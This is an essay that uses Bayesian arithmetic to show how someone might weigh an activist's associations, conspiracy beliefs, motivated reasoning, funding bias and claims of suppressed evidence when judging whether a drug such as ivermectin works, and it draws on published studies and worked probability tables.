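Most associations matter to a claim only as evidence of whether the person vouching for it is reliable. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more common the association is among unreliable speakers than among reliable ones. Suppose the neighbour starts out thinking the activist has a 50% chance of being reliable, which in the earlier example gave the drug a 16% chance of working. He guesses that 25% of unreliable campaigners share posts about phone masts, compared with 5% of reliable ones. Her posts should lower his trust in her from 50% to 17%, and his confidence in the drug from 16% to 11%. Suppose also that 50% of unreliable campaigners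 and 45% of reliable ones vote for her party. Her vote alone would lower his trust only to 47%, and his confidence in the drug to 15%.

These percentages are guesses, but writing them down shows what the neighbour would have to believe to justify his reaction. To treat her vote as seriously as her posts, he'd have to think her party is five times as popular among unreliable campaigners as among reliable ones.

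### Counting expert rejection only once

A community's support for a claim may add nothing to what people already know about whether the claim is true, even if most of what the community supports is false. Many people overlook this when they conclude that a claim must be false because the communities that support it distrust every official body and support many false claims.

Suppose again that there are 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and that experts have now examined all of them. They reject 20 of the drugs that work and 810 of those that don't. Rejection attracts anti-establishment communities, so they take up 60% of the rejected drugs, whether or not the drugs work, and 10% of the accepted ones.

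| Group of drugs | Work | Don't work | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Experts reject | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| Experts reject, communities support | 12 | 486 | 2.4% |
| Experts accept | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Experts accept, communities support | 8 | 9 | 47% |
| Communities support, experts' view unknown | 20 | 495 | 3.9% |

Someone who knows only that the communities support a drug should lower his confidence from 10% to 3.9%. They support 55% of the drugs that don't work and only 20% of those that do, so their support has a likelihood ratio of 0.36. But someone who knows that experts have rejected the drug is already at 2.4%, and he should stay there when he hears who supports it, because the experts' verdict screens off the communities' support. If he multiplies his odds by 0.36 as well, he gets 0.9%, which is too low because he has counted the experts' rejection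 twice, once directly and once through the supporters it attracted.

The communities' support would matter if they took up rejected drugs that work at a different rate from those that don't. Suppose they took up 60% of the rejected drugs that don't work but only 30% of those that do, perhaps because people in universities defend the good ones and the communities' support is less needed. Then 1.2% of the rejected drugs they support would work. If instead the communities included many working doctors who notice real effects in their patients, they might take up 90% of the rejected drugs that work, and the figure would rise to 3.6%. Choosing between these possibilities would require a list of the rejected claims that the communities passed over as well as those they adopted. Without one, the sensible ratio is 1. The 0.36 doesn't apply to a drug that experts haven't examined yet, because the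 communities have no rejection to react to.

Experts may also repeat one another, as the ten activists did. Levy thinks they rarely do so blindly, since even young children reject implausible things their parents tell them.

### Whether conspiracy beliefs come in clusters

The neighbour guessed that phone-mast posts are more common among unreliable campaigners. The best-known support for guesses like his is the finding that people who believe one conspiracy theory are more likely to believe others. Goertzel (1994), in *Belief in Conspiracy Theories*, found this when he surveyed 348 residents of southwestern New Jersey about ten conspiracy theories. Belief also correlated with low trust in other people, insecurity about employment and anomia, a sense that society's rules have broken down. Goertzel suggested that such beliefs form a "monological" system, in which each conspiracy theory serves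 as evidence for the rest. Researchers have since often found the same correlation between conspiracy beliefs, though their findings about believers depend partly on which theories they ask about.

Goertzel also found that most respondents thought several of the ten theories were at least probably true. If most people believe some conspiracy theory, a campaigner's belief in one is weak evidence that she is less reliable than anybody else. Believing many, or believing one that the public widely knows to be baseless, might distinguish her.

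In 2012, Michael Wood, Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton published *Dead and Alive*. In one of their studies, people who gave more credence to the theory that Princess Diana faked her own death also gave more credence to the theory that she was murdered. In another, with 102 participants, the same was true of the theories that Osama bin Laden was already dead when American forces raided his compound and that he was still alive after the raid. Journalists and academics reported that conspiracy theorists believe contradictory things.

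Hagen (2018), in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Belief Systems*, shows that the studies did not find that people believe contradictory conspiracy theories. The average rating for the theory that Diana faked her death was 1.52 on a scale from 1 to 7, so hardly anyone believed it. Ratings of two theories can correlate even when people reject one of them. If one person rates the faked death 1 and the murder 2, and another rates them 2 and 4, the ratings rise together although neither person believes that Diana faked her death. The bin Laden study asked how plausible, convincing, coherent and worth considering each theory was, and a person can find two incompatible theories worth considering. Hagen uses an example from the philosopher Lee Basham, in which a man who has lost his keys strongly suspects that they are in the front door and equally suspects that they are in the kitchen, without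 thinking that they are in both places.

Wood and his colleagues found that belief in an official cover-up entirely explained the correlation between the two bin Laden theories. Hagen thinks this makes the participants reasonable, since a person who distrusts the government should find most alternatives to its account more plausible than a trusting person does. He says the same about a study by Viren Swami and others, in which people who believed existing conspiracy theories were more likely to believe one the researchers had invented about Red Bull.

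Hagen's defence of these people's reasoning is convincing, but people can reason consistently and still be unreliable sources. If general distrust of officials makes a woman find any story that contradicts them more plausible, including one that psychologists made up, then her support for such a story is weak evidence that it is true. Her neighbour can accept everything in Hagen's critique and still give the woman's word less weight on subjects where officials have taken a position, though he has no similar reason to doubt her about gardening.

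The distrust is also selective. Tsapos (2024), in *Should we worry about conspiracy theorists rejecting experts?*, knows of no study showing that conspiracy theorists reject all experts, and cites several in which they quote experts who agree with them. Doctors for the Truth did so constantly. An activist who cites an immunologist may be reporting that immunologist's view accurately, so the neighbour should ask how many other immunologists the activist passed over to find this one.

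### Whose ties, and what kind

A tie matters most when it belongs to someone who produced the evidence. Wakefield's fraud destroyed the value of his study because he himself described the 12 children. If he had been honest and careful, the study would have been just as good after cranks adopted it. It therefore helps to check when a movement became involved. If hospital doctors propose a drug in April and a conspiratorial movement takes it up in September, the movement's beliefs are not evidence about how the doctors collected their original data. But they are relevant to anything the movement produces from September onwards, including its choice of which studies to publicise.

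Anderson counts only voluntary association, and her climate case shows that some ties are not chosen. A report by the minority staff of a US Senate committee listed more than 700 scientists who supposedly rejected the theory of global warming. Some of them accepted the theory and had protested in vain about being listed. A movement's website may likewise name a researcher who has never heard of the movement.

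People who campaign side by side may also have nothing in common but an opponent. One member of a movement against a health agency may have read the trials and think that the agency misjudged them, while another thinks that the agency works for a secret world government. It would be unfair to consider the first member less reliable because of the second, unless they reasoned in the same way, for instance by both assuming that every unfavourable trial was bought. A useful check is to replace the drug in the movement's argument with another of the movement's causes, such as the phone-mast theory. If the argument would support that theory just as well, the two beliefs share a method, and the failure of one is evidence about the other.

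Political identity is usually a weaker sign of unreliability than belief in a specific false claim, because a vote mostly reflects what someone values, while a false belief about how a virus spreads is a medical error. Group loyalty can still affect what people say. According to *Believing to belong*, people sometimes accept testimony in order to belong to a group, even when they think the source is inaccurate. The neighbour might therefore trust the activist less on questions that have become marks of loyalty to her party, and about as much as anyone else on other questions.

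The neighbour should expect the same of himself. Anderson reports experiments by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues, who showed people the photographs and impressive credentials of supposed climate experts. When an expert said the risk was high, 89% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values called him trustworthy and knowledgeable, against 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the same expert said the risk was low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second did. The neighbour could therefore decide which signs he will count before he learns which side the speaker is on.

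The neighbour can learn more from leaders' ties than from members' ties. The blog post *On keeping one's distance from those who lack epistemic virtues* (2012) compares a colleague who does good work but holds one absurd belief with a think tank that does good work but publishes absurd views on other subjects. The colleague's good work is evidence that the absurdity hasn't spread. The think tank is more worrying, because the managers who allowed the absurd views to appear also recruit and supervise everyone else. The same reasoning applies to movements. In any movement with 50,000 members, some will hold absurd beliefs, and an opponent who searches for them will find them. It means more if the people who choose the speakers, write the leaflets and decide which studies to promote hold such beliefs, because their judgment affects everything the neighbour hears from the movement.

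### Distrusting conspiracy theories as a class

Philosophers disagree about whether it is ever fair to distrust a theory because it is a conspiracy theory. Generalists think people may distrust such theories as a class, while particularists think each theory must be judged on its own evidence. Many particularists point out that conspiracies are common in history, and Charles Pigden has called the general suspicion of conspiracy theories an "idiotic superstition".

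Part of the dispute is about what counts as a conspiracy theory. If any theory about a secret plot is one, then so is the accepted account of the attacks of September 11, 2001, since Al Qaeda planned them in secret. In *Some problems with particularism*, the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris (2022) uses a narrower definition, in which a conspiracy theory alleges a plot and contradicts the consensus of the relevant authorities, meaning the people with credentials and positions in the subject. Under this definition, the claim that the US National Security Agency was spying on Americans on a large scale may once have been a conspiracy theory, but it no longer is.

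Harris accepts that evidence should decide each case, but he rejects the stronger claim that there is no evidence against conspiracy theories as a class. He points to their record. When the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, theories appeared that linked it to Hillary Clinton. Followers of QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, saw a coded message in the 17 flags behind Donald Trump at his farewell address, because Q is the seventeenth letter. They also suggested that Joe Biden had been swapped for a hologram, a clone or the actor James Woods. At most one of those three can be true, so at least two must be false. Harris doesn't give an exact proportion, but he thinks the vast majority of past conspiracy theories were false and that a new one therefore deserves a low prior probability.

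Particularists reply by citing conspiracy theories that turned out to be true. M. R. X. Dentith has argued that Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 showed that people underestimate how likely political conspiracies are. Harris answers that even many true cases don't settle the prior probability that a conspiracy theory is true, because that depends on the proportion of theories that are true, and there are a great many false ones.

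Harris seems right about this, but his low prior has a narrower use than it may appear. Suppose that, of 1,000 conspiracy theories, 900 are preposterous and all false, while 100 are sober and 10 of those are true. Then 1% of all the theories are true, but 10% of the sober ones are. Harris allows for this, since he means his prior to apply only before anyone looks at the details. But people nearly always hear some of the details along with the theory, so the rate for the whole class soon no longer applies. His definition also includes rejection by the authorities, so anyone who starts from his prior has already counted that rejection and would repeat the mistake in the table by counting it again.

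A low prior doesn't rule out belief either. If a plot has a 1% chance of being real, and someone produces documents that are 10,000 times more likely to exist if it is real than if it isn't, the probability rises to 99%. Snowden's documents were evidence of this kind.

Dentith's position in *Conspiracy Theories and Their Investigator(s)* (2017) is closer to Harris's than the labels suggest. Dentith wants members of the public, journalists, police and politicians to investigate conspiracy theories together, in communities that include people who doubt the theory is worth investigating. Dentith compares an investigator to a detective who suspects a murdered woman's husband because husbands are so often guilty. This is reasoning from a base rate, which is all Harris needs. Dentith also concedes that antisemitic conspiracy theories, which routinely prove baseless and do great harm, deserve attention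 only when new and compelling evidence appears.

The remaining disagreement is largely about who should investigate. *When to Dismiss Conspiracy Theories Out of Hand* defends the layperson who rejects a conspiracy theory because it contradicts a reliable source, even if he can't answer the arguments for it, since nobody has the time or training to examine them all. A journalist can still be right to look into the same theory, because she may find out whether the layperson's source deserved his trust.

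The neighbour can accept all of this and still have learned little about the drug. "Ivermectin lowers the risk of death" isn't a conspiracy theory, although "officials are hiding the fact that it does" is one. The two claims also need different experts. Tsapos notes that a virologist might establish whether a virus came from a laboratory but not whether officials conspired to hide it. If the neighbour gives the drug a 10% chance of working and thinks that officials would hide only one working drug in a hundred, the chance that it works and they are hiding it is 0.1%. He can therefore dismiss the plot almost completely and still give the drug a 10% chance. But he can't judge the two claims separately once good trials have found no benefit and the movement says that someone rigged them, because then the drug can hardly work unless the trials were rigged.

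## Allowing for motivated reasoning among activists and their opponents

The activist may believe in the drug partly because she wants to. She has campaigned for it for two years and quarrelled with her family over it, so she would hate to find out that it doesn't work. Motivated reasoning means seeking, weighing or reporting evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants. Her opponents may reason the same way. An official who told the public that the drug was useless would hate to be wrong, and a company that sells a rival treatment would lose money if the drug worked.

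People see motivated reasoning more easily in the other side than in their own. Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, asked 951 visitors to a research website how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Supporters of each party thought the other party's supporters were much more biased than their own. Someone judging a movement's claims therefore can't rely on their impression of who is biased.

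### How much partisans favour their own side

Ditto and his co-authors also combined the results of many earlier studies in a meta-analysis. They included only American experiments in which people judged nearly identical information that either suited their politics or didn't. In a famous one from 1979, Charles Lord and his colleagues gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment made-up studies of whether it deters murder. The studies had the same methods and opposite results. Both groups thought the research was better when the result supported their view. In another experiment, Democrats and Republicans read the same welfare policy, and both liked it more when they thought their own party supported it.

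Across 51 experiments with 18,815 participants, the average correlation between how well information suited people and how favourably they judged it was 0.245, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That is about what you would see if 62% of people approved of information that suited them and 38% approved of the same information when it didn't. The correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

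Ditto and colleagues estimate that the true effect ranges from almost nothing to about 0.49, depending on the experiment. The average was 0.266 in published studies and 0.139 in the nine unpublished ones, so the published figure may be too high. The bias also varied by topic. In an experiment about the Zika virus, conservatives showed a clear bias (0.208) and liberals almost none (0.026). In one about abortion, liberals were biased (0.338) and conservatives, if anything, leaned against their own side. It is therefore hard to predict from someone's party how biased they will be about a particular drug.

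Few of the participants had any professional stake in the subject. The bias was 0.199 in a sample of 88 bureaucrats and 0.389 in a sample of 30 mayors, but these samples are too small to show whether officials differ from anyone else.

Jonathan Baron and John Jost replied in *False Equivalence* (2019) that the researchers whose experiments went into the meta-analysis had chosen their topics for other purposes, and in ways that hid differences between left and right. Ditto's team answered in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) that most of those researchers weren't comparing the two sides at all. They added that psychologists, who are mostly liberal, might just as easily have picked topics that made conservatives look bad. This dispute matters a good deal for American politics but not much for the neighbour, since neither team thinks that the left or the right is free of bias. Baron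 and Jost's other objection affects him more, because it casts doubt on whether the experiments measured bias at all.

### Wanting something to be true and expecting it to be true

Baron and Jost argue that it is rational to judge new information by what one already believes. Suppose two doctors read the same trial, which reports that a drug helps, and neither cares whether it does. Before reading it, one was 90% confident that the drug helps and the other only 10%. Both assume that 70% of such trials are sound, that a sound trial gets the right answer nine times in ten, and that a flawed one reports a benefit half the time, whether or not the drug works. The first doctor should now think the trial is 79% likely to be sound, and the second 46%. An experimenter would see the first praise the trial and the second criticise it, as in the capital punishment experiment, although neither had a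 preference about the result.

Different prior beliefs can produce what looks like motivated reasoning, a difficulty known as the identification problem. *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2019) reviewed research on why Democrats and Republicans disagree about the climate. It concluded that the evidence fits motivated reasoning and an alternative explanation equally well, namely that people are trying to be accurate but disagree about which evidence is credible.

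In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) describe a problem with the two usual designs for experiments on such reasoning. One design changes a study's result and keeps its methods the same. But a result that people dislike is usually also one they didn't expect, so the experimenter has changed two things at once. The other design changes which party endorses a policy, but an endorsement is some evidence about the policy.

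Ditto's team had anticipated this and included only experiments in which people judged the information itself, not those that asked only what people believed afterwards. They point out that under Bayes' rule, the formula behind the odds calculations, a prior can affect the final belief but can't set the likelihood ratio. Someone who judged every study by whether it agreed with him could never learn that he was wrong. Kahan's *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* proposes an experimental design to separate this kind of reasoning from ordinary updating.

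The two doctors show that each side has a point. The sceptical doctor may reasonably think the trial only 46% likely to be sound. But he has to use his initial estimate of 70% to work out how far the trial should change his mind, which raises his confidence in the drug from 10% to 28%. Using 46% would repeat the pre-screening mistake and raise it to only 19%. A low rating of an unwelcome study can therefore be rational. Most of the experiments recorded only the ratings, so they can't show how many people went on to make the mistake. Ditto's team also report that most laypeople regard such results as evidence of bias, but few laypeople would have done this calculation.

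It often makes little difference to the neighbour whether the activist praises a trial because she hoped for its result or because she already believed it. Either way, he learns less about the trial from her praise than from a neutral reader's. But he can ask her why she believes the result, because she may have good grounds, such as three other trials she has read, or nothing more than hope.

### What taking a side does to people

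Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, avoid the identification problem by varying the order in which people receive information. Someone who reasons properly should end up with the same belief in either order. If a person interprets arguments differently after learning which conclusion suits her, her prior belief can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both orders.

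In Little and Nunnari's first experiment, people read about real American ballot proposals that had supporters and opponents in both parties. The researchers randomly varied whether the endorsements shown came mainly from a person's own party, and whether people saw them before or after the reasons for and against. The endorsements had a large effect, more than twice that of a reason in the proposal's favour. But they had no more effect when people saw them before the reasons than when they saw them after. If party loyalty had coloured how people read the reasons, seeing the endorsements first should have increased their effect.

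In the second experiment, which left the parties out, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the proposal, and others only afterwards. Among those who learned their side afterwards, people arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people arguing against. Among those who knew their side from the start, the gap was nearly 12%. The extra few points came from reading the same information with a side to defend. It is less clear how this happened. People were not significantly better at remembering information that helped their side, though an unplanned later analysis suggested that their opinions had already begun to drift while they were reading.

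Little and Nunnari speculate that activists and politicians are the people most prone to motivated reasoning because they spend much of their time arguing. This is a reasonable guess, but the participants in their study were not activists and didn't choose their side. A campaigner may have joined her cause because the evidence persuaded her, so it would help to know whether she read it before or after she joined.

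If arguing causes the bias, then a company's spokesman, an official defending a decision he has announced and a professor well known for debunking the drug should be biased too. The experiments give some reason to think that activists are more biased than people who merely have an opinion, but not that they are more biased than others who argue for a living. Nobody seems to have tested all these groups in the same way.

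### Scientists with opinions

Scientists have opinions about their subjects too. In an experiment that Borjas and Breznau describe, psychologists reviewed one of two manuscripts about students who had occupied a campus building. The manuscripts were identical except that one reported higher well-being among the activists than among other students, and the other reported lower. Left-leaning reviewers rated the manuscript more highly when it reported higher well-being among the activists. Norwegian researchers also rated a made-up study's design more highly when its conclusion suited the left.

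These experiments are about judging other people's work, and they have the same identification problem as the rest. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) looked at how researchers produce their own results. The organisers gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. The researchers first reported their own views on immigration. The organisers promised everyone co-authorship whatever they found, to remove the usual temptation to find something striking.

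The results varied widely. Of 1,253 statistical models, a little more than half showed no significant effect, a quarter showed that immigration reduced support and 17% showed that it increased support. The teams drew 89 conclusions, as some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and judged that the data couldn't test it in 12. Neither the teams' views on immigration nor their expertise was significantly associated with their results. The organisers could not explain 95% of the variation.

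The spread is less alarming than it sounds. Engzell (2023) points out in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that the teams were testing several hypotheses, since immigration might affect opinions about housing and pensions differently. Most of the estimates were close to zero, and much of the variation was between models from the same team. Still, two honest researchers can disagree about the same data, so the neighbour can't infer from a disagreement that one of them is biased.

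Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the same experiment and reached a different conclusion about the influence of the researchers' views. They compared 31 teams that favoured immigration with nine that opposed it and the moderates in between. Of the anti-immigration teams' estimates, 11.9% showed a significant negative effect, against 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams' estimates. The average estimates were close, at −0.019 and 0.014, but the gap grew to 0.085 after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines, experience and team size.

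They traced about two-thirds of this gap to combinations of five choices, such as which countries to include and whether to measure immigration as the number of immigrants living in a country or the number arriving. They think the original analysis missed the effect because it held such choices constant. Comparing only researchers who made the same choices hides any effect that politics had on their results by influencing those choices.

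That is a good argument, but the finding is fragile. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but found that the way Borjas and Breznau had coded disciplines effectively left out four teams, with 80 estimates that went against the pattern. When they put those teams back in, the effect was no longer significant. A blog post about the dispute, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, adds that they found no significant effect in any of 81 reasonable alternative analyses.

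In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusions. They had reason to adjust for discipline, which may shape both a researcher's politics and preferred methods. But their evidence is weak, because the effect depends on how one classifies four of 71 teams. With only nine anti-immigration teams, the data also can't rule out a moderate effect.

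Critics can have motives too. Brodeur (2026) and his co-authors, who organise large-scale attempts to reproduce published research, warn that some people doing this work may search for analyses in which the original result disappears. Nothing suggests that Auspurg and Brüderl did so, and they reported failing to find the effect across many analyses, not just one.

### Money and loyalty to a treatment

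The evidence about money is closer to the neighbour's question, because it comes from trials of treatments. A Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies reached favourable results and conclusions more often when manufacturers paid for them than when others did. The usual checks for risk of bias, which rate how likely a trial's design or conduct is to have distorted its result, didn't explain the difference. So a reader who finds nothing wrong with a company's trial still has some reason for caution.

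Researchers can favour a treatment without profiting from it. In psychotherapy, meta-analyses have found that a therapy tends to do better when the people running the trial believe in it. Psychologists call this belief researcher allegiance. A doctor who has publicly championed ivermectin may have a similar bias even without owning shares in any company.

Prior beliefs also complicate these findings. A company may pay for large trials only of drugs it already has good reason to think will work, and its trials would then succeed more often even if it ran them perfectly. A therapist may believe in a therapy because it did well in her earlier trials. The gap between the results of interested and independent researchers is therefore better treated as an upper limit on how much motive distorts results than as a direct measure.

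### Turning a motive into a discount

Suppose a neutral team's trial would favour a drug 80% of the time if the drug works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. A favourable result then has a likelihood ratio of 4. Now suppose a team that badly wants the drug to work turns one in four of its unfavourable results into favourable ones, perhaps by dropping patients whose results don't fit or reporting a different outcome. If the drug works, the team gets 20 unfavourable results in every 100 trials and changes 5 of them, so 85% of its results are favourable. If the drug doesn't work, it gets 80 unfavourable results and changes 20, so 40% are favourable. The likelihood ratio falls to 85/40, or about 2.1.

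The formula, where m is the share of unfavourable results that the team turns around, is:

Likelihood ratio = (0.8 + 0.2 × m) / (0.2 + 0.8 × m)

| Unfavourable results turned around | Favourable if the drug works | Favourable if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | New probability, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% |
| 10% | 82% | 28% | 2.9 | 25% |
| 25% | 85% | 40% | 2.1 | 19% |
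| 50% | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |

Nearly all the damage from the motive comes from drugs that don't work, since those produce most of the unfavourable results for the team to change. However strong the motive is, the likelihood ratio never falls below 1. A motive therefore weakens the support for a finding, as an unreliable source does, but isn't evidence that the finding is false.

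The neighbour can estimate m by comparing company trials with independent ones, as Lundh's group did. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 50% of independent trials and 65% of company trials are favourable. If the companies tested equally good drugs, they turned around 15 of every 50 unfavourable results, or 30%, which gives a ratio of about 2. If they picked better drugs, and neutral researchers would have found in favour of 60% of them, the companies turned around only 5 of every 40, which gives a ratio of 2.75. If he doesn't know which is right, he could use a value in between.

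The partisan experiments measured how people judge studies, so they apply to a different case, in which the activist reads a trial and tells the neighbour that it is sound. Suppose a neutral reader approves 70% of sound trials and 30% of flawed ones, a ratio of 2.3. The average bias in the meta-analysis is equivalent to about 12 extra points of approval for a study whose conclusion the reader likes, which would raise these rates to 82% and 42% and lower the ratio to just under 2. If the activist is no more biased than the average partisan, her opinion of the trial is worth nearly as much as that of a neutral reader with the same skill. Distrusting her much more would require a reason specific to her, such as her having repeated a claim after somebody refuted it.

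A motive can also affect which trials people hear about. Suppose ten neutral teams test the drug honestly, and the activist shows the neighbour one favourable trial without mentioning the others. If the drug doesn't work, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten trials would favour it. If it does work, this is almost certain, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.1. With three trials to choose from, it would be 2. The trial she shows him may be flawless, so reading it more carefully won't help, and he needs to know how many trials there were.

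If the neighbour puts the activist's reliability at 30% because she is a campaigner, that figure already accounts for her motive. The separate discount for motive applies to findings, where he accepts that the team ran a trial and reported a result but wonders how the team reached it.

### The same discount for the other side

The arithmetic is the same for a company that sells a rival treatment, or for an agency that has staked its reputation on the drug being useless. Suppose the company turns one in four results that favour the drug into results against it. If the drug works, 40% of the company's trials come out against it, and if the drug doesn't work, 85% do. An unfavourable result is then 0.47 times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't, compared with 0.25 times for a neutral team. The company's result lowers the neighbour's confidence from 10% to 5%, while a neutral team's would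 lower it to just under 3%.

People rarely allow for motivated reasoning on both sides. The activist dismisses the company's trial because the company paid for it, and the official dismisses the activist's trial because a campaigner ran it. If both trials are equally good and both teams equally motivated, the two results cancel, since 2.1 multiplied by 0.47 is about 1. The neighbour is back at 10% and needs a trial by somebody who doesn't mind how it turns out.

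The two sides' motives may not be equally strong. A health agency usually has several aims at once, and it would face serious blame if it wrongly rejected a cheap drug during an epidemic. A company may lose a great deal of money if a cheap rival works, but regulators may inspect its trial records, which makes results harder to change. The neighbour should therefore estimate m separately for each source, considering what the source would gain by distorting the evidence and how easily it could do so without being caught.

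The discount applies only to results that suit the source's motive. If a team that wants a drug to work reports a quarter of its unfavourable results as favourable, it reports an unfavourable result 15% of the time if the drug works and 60% of the time if it doesn't. The ratio is 0.25, the same as for a neutral team, whose figures would be 20% and 80%. So a trial by the drug's supporters that finds no benefit deserves full weight, and so does a trial by a rival company that finds the drug works.

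### Practices that shrink the correction

Researchers can make it harder to turn a result around, usually by preregistering a study, which means publishing its plan before collecting or seeing the data. Those who do deserve a smaller discount. A team that has committed to counting deaths after 28 days can't quietly switch to counting days in hospital. If preregistration cut the share of bad results turned around from 25% to 10%, the ratio in the table would rise from 2.1 to 2.9. Registering trials in advance also lets the neighbour see how many there were, so he can tell when an activist shows him only one in ten.

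Preregistering a plan doesn't remove every opportunity for motivated reasoning. Breznau's teams had to submit their plans before running their models, and their results still conflicted. They had also worked with part of the data beforehand, because their first task was to reproduce an earlier study. A researcher who already knows the data may choose a plan she expects to give the result she wants. Preregistration is more useful in a new drug trial, where nobody yet knows which patients will die. It also works only if someone compares the plan with the published report.

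Sharing data lets people with the opposite motive look for mistakes. Auspurg and Brüderl could find the four missing teams only because they had the data to rerun the analysis. Breznau and his co-organisers also checked the teams' code, and some teams' results changed when the organisers couldn't reproduce them. So it counts in a movement's favour if it publishes its patient records and a hostile statistician checks them and finds nothing wrong. Sharing data is less useful if nobody has checked it, and it can't reveal trials that the movement left out.

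When analysts have many choices to make, it also helps to see how much the result depends on them. According to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* (2023), 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans, and no two prepared the data in the same way. Researchers can now run and report every reasonable version of an analysis, which they call a multiverse analysis. If a drug lowers deaths in 90 of 100 versions, the neighbour has less reason to worry about which version a motivated team would have picked. If it does so in only 10, a team that reported one of those 10 may have been honest, but he can learn little from its result.

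In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree in advance on what each result would mean. Ditto's team and Baron and Jost argued about the choice of topics only after the results were in, when each side knew which choices would have helped it. If they had chosen the topics together beforehand, they might have avoided that part of the argument. An ivermectin campaigner and a sceptic could agree on the dose, how soon after infection patients should take it and which outcome to count. The campaigner could then hardly blame a finding of no benefit on too low a dose, and the sceptic couldn't blame a finding of benefit on the choice of outcome. The neighbour could use a ratio close to the neutral 4 or 0.25, even though everyone who designed the trial had wanted a particular answer.

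## Testing the claim that the evidence is being suppressed

When the neighbour points out that no health agency recommends the drug, the activist replies that the agencies know it works and are hiding the evidence. If she is right, he can learn little from the lack of a recommendation. *The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories* (2020), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes conspiracy theories as the only theories that predict a lack of evidence in their favour, and even evidence against them. Real conspirators do hide evidence, so this doesn't show that the activist is wrong. But the neighbour can't settle the matter by looking for evidence she says is hidden, so he has to ask how likely it is that anyone could hide it.

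### What silence means if someone may be hiding the evidence

In the earlier example, independent experts would stay silent about 20% of the drugs that work and 90% of those that don't, so their silence lowered the probability that the drug works from 10% to 2.4%. That assumed nobody was interfering. Now let s be the probability that, if the drug works, somebody would suppress the evidence and succeed. Successful suppression makes silence certain, so:

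P(silence | works) = s + (1 − s) × 0.2

Likelihood ratio = P(silence | works) / 0.9

| Chance of successful suppression (s) | Silence if the drug works | Likelihood ratio | New probability, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.22 | 2.4% |
| 1% | 21% | 0.23 | 2.5% |
| 10% | 28% | 0.31 | 3.3% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.67 | 6.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 1.11 | 11% |

If officials are silent, someone who puts s, the probability of suppression, at 1% should lower their confidence in the drug almost as much as if suppression were impossible, while someone who puts it at 50% should lower their confidence only to 6.9%. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same silence and still disagree about whether the drug works, because they disagree about how likely officials are to suppress the evidence.

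Even if suppression were certain, the probability would be 11%, about where it started. An activist who convinces the neighbour that officials would hide a working drug has only brought his estimate back to about 10%, and she still needs a trial to raise it further.

Trials that find no benefit are harder to attribute to suppression than a lack of published evidence is. Suppose a good trial finds no benefit 20% of the time if the drug works and 80% of the time if it doesn't, and five such trials in different countries all find none. If rigging is impossible, the neighbour's confidence that the drug works falls from 10% to about 0.01%. If he allows a 1% chance that one plot would rig all five trials of a working drug, his confidence falls only to 0.35%, nearly all of which is the chance that the drug works and the trials were rigged. A sixth trial finding no benefit won't lower it further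 if the same plot would have rigged that one too.

### Who would have to keep quiet

"They are hiding it" is too vague to give the neighbour a reason to choose 1% or 50%. He can ask the activist who would have to know about it, how many people that is, and how long they have kept quiet. He can also ask what any of them would gain by talking, and who outside the plot would gain by publishing the evidence.

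Money seems to motivate whistleblowers more than reputation does. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part in detecting the frauds, while investors, auditors and the financial regulator were not the main detectors. People were more likely to blow the whistle if they had access to information or could earn money from it. The prospect of a better reputation generally had little effect, except on journalists in large cases. A nurse who suspects that a trial's results are false may therefore stay quiet, because she could lose her job and has little to gain. But if a generic drug saved lives, its manufacturer would have a financial reason to reveal the evidence, because it would sell more of the drug, and so would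 a health service, because it would spend less on hospital beds.

Rivals are often the best check on a claim of suppression. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, is sceptical of most arguments that conspiracies tend to be exposed, but he gives considerable weight to Goertzel's observation that Soviet astronomers tracked the American moon landing. They had the instruments to detect a fake and a strong motive to expose one. Governments that are hostile to each other also run separate drug regulators. If the activist's claim would require the American, Russian and Chinese governments to keep the same secret, the neighbour should make s very small.

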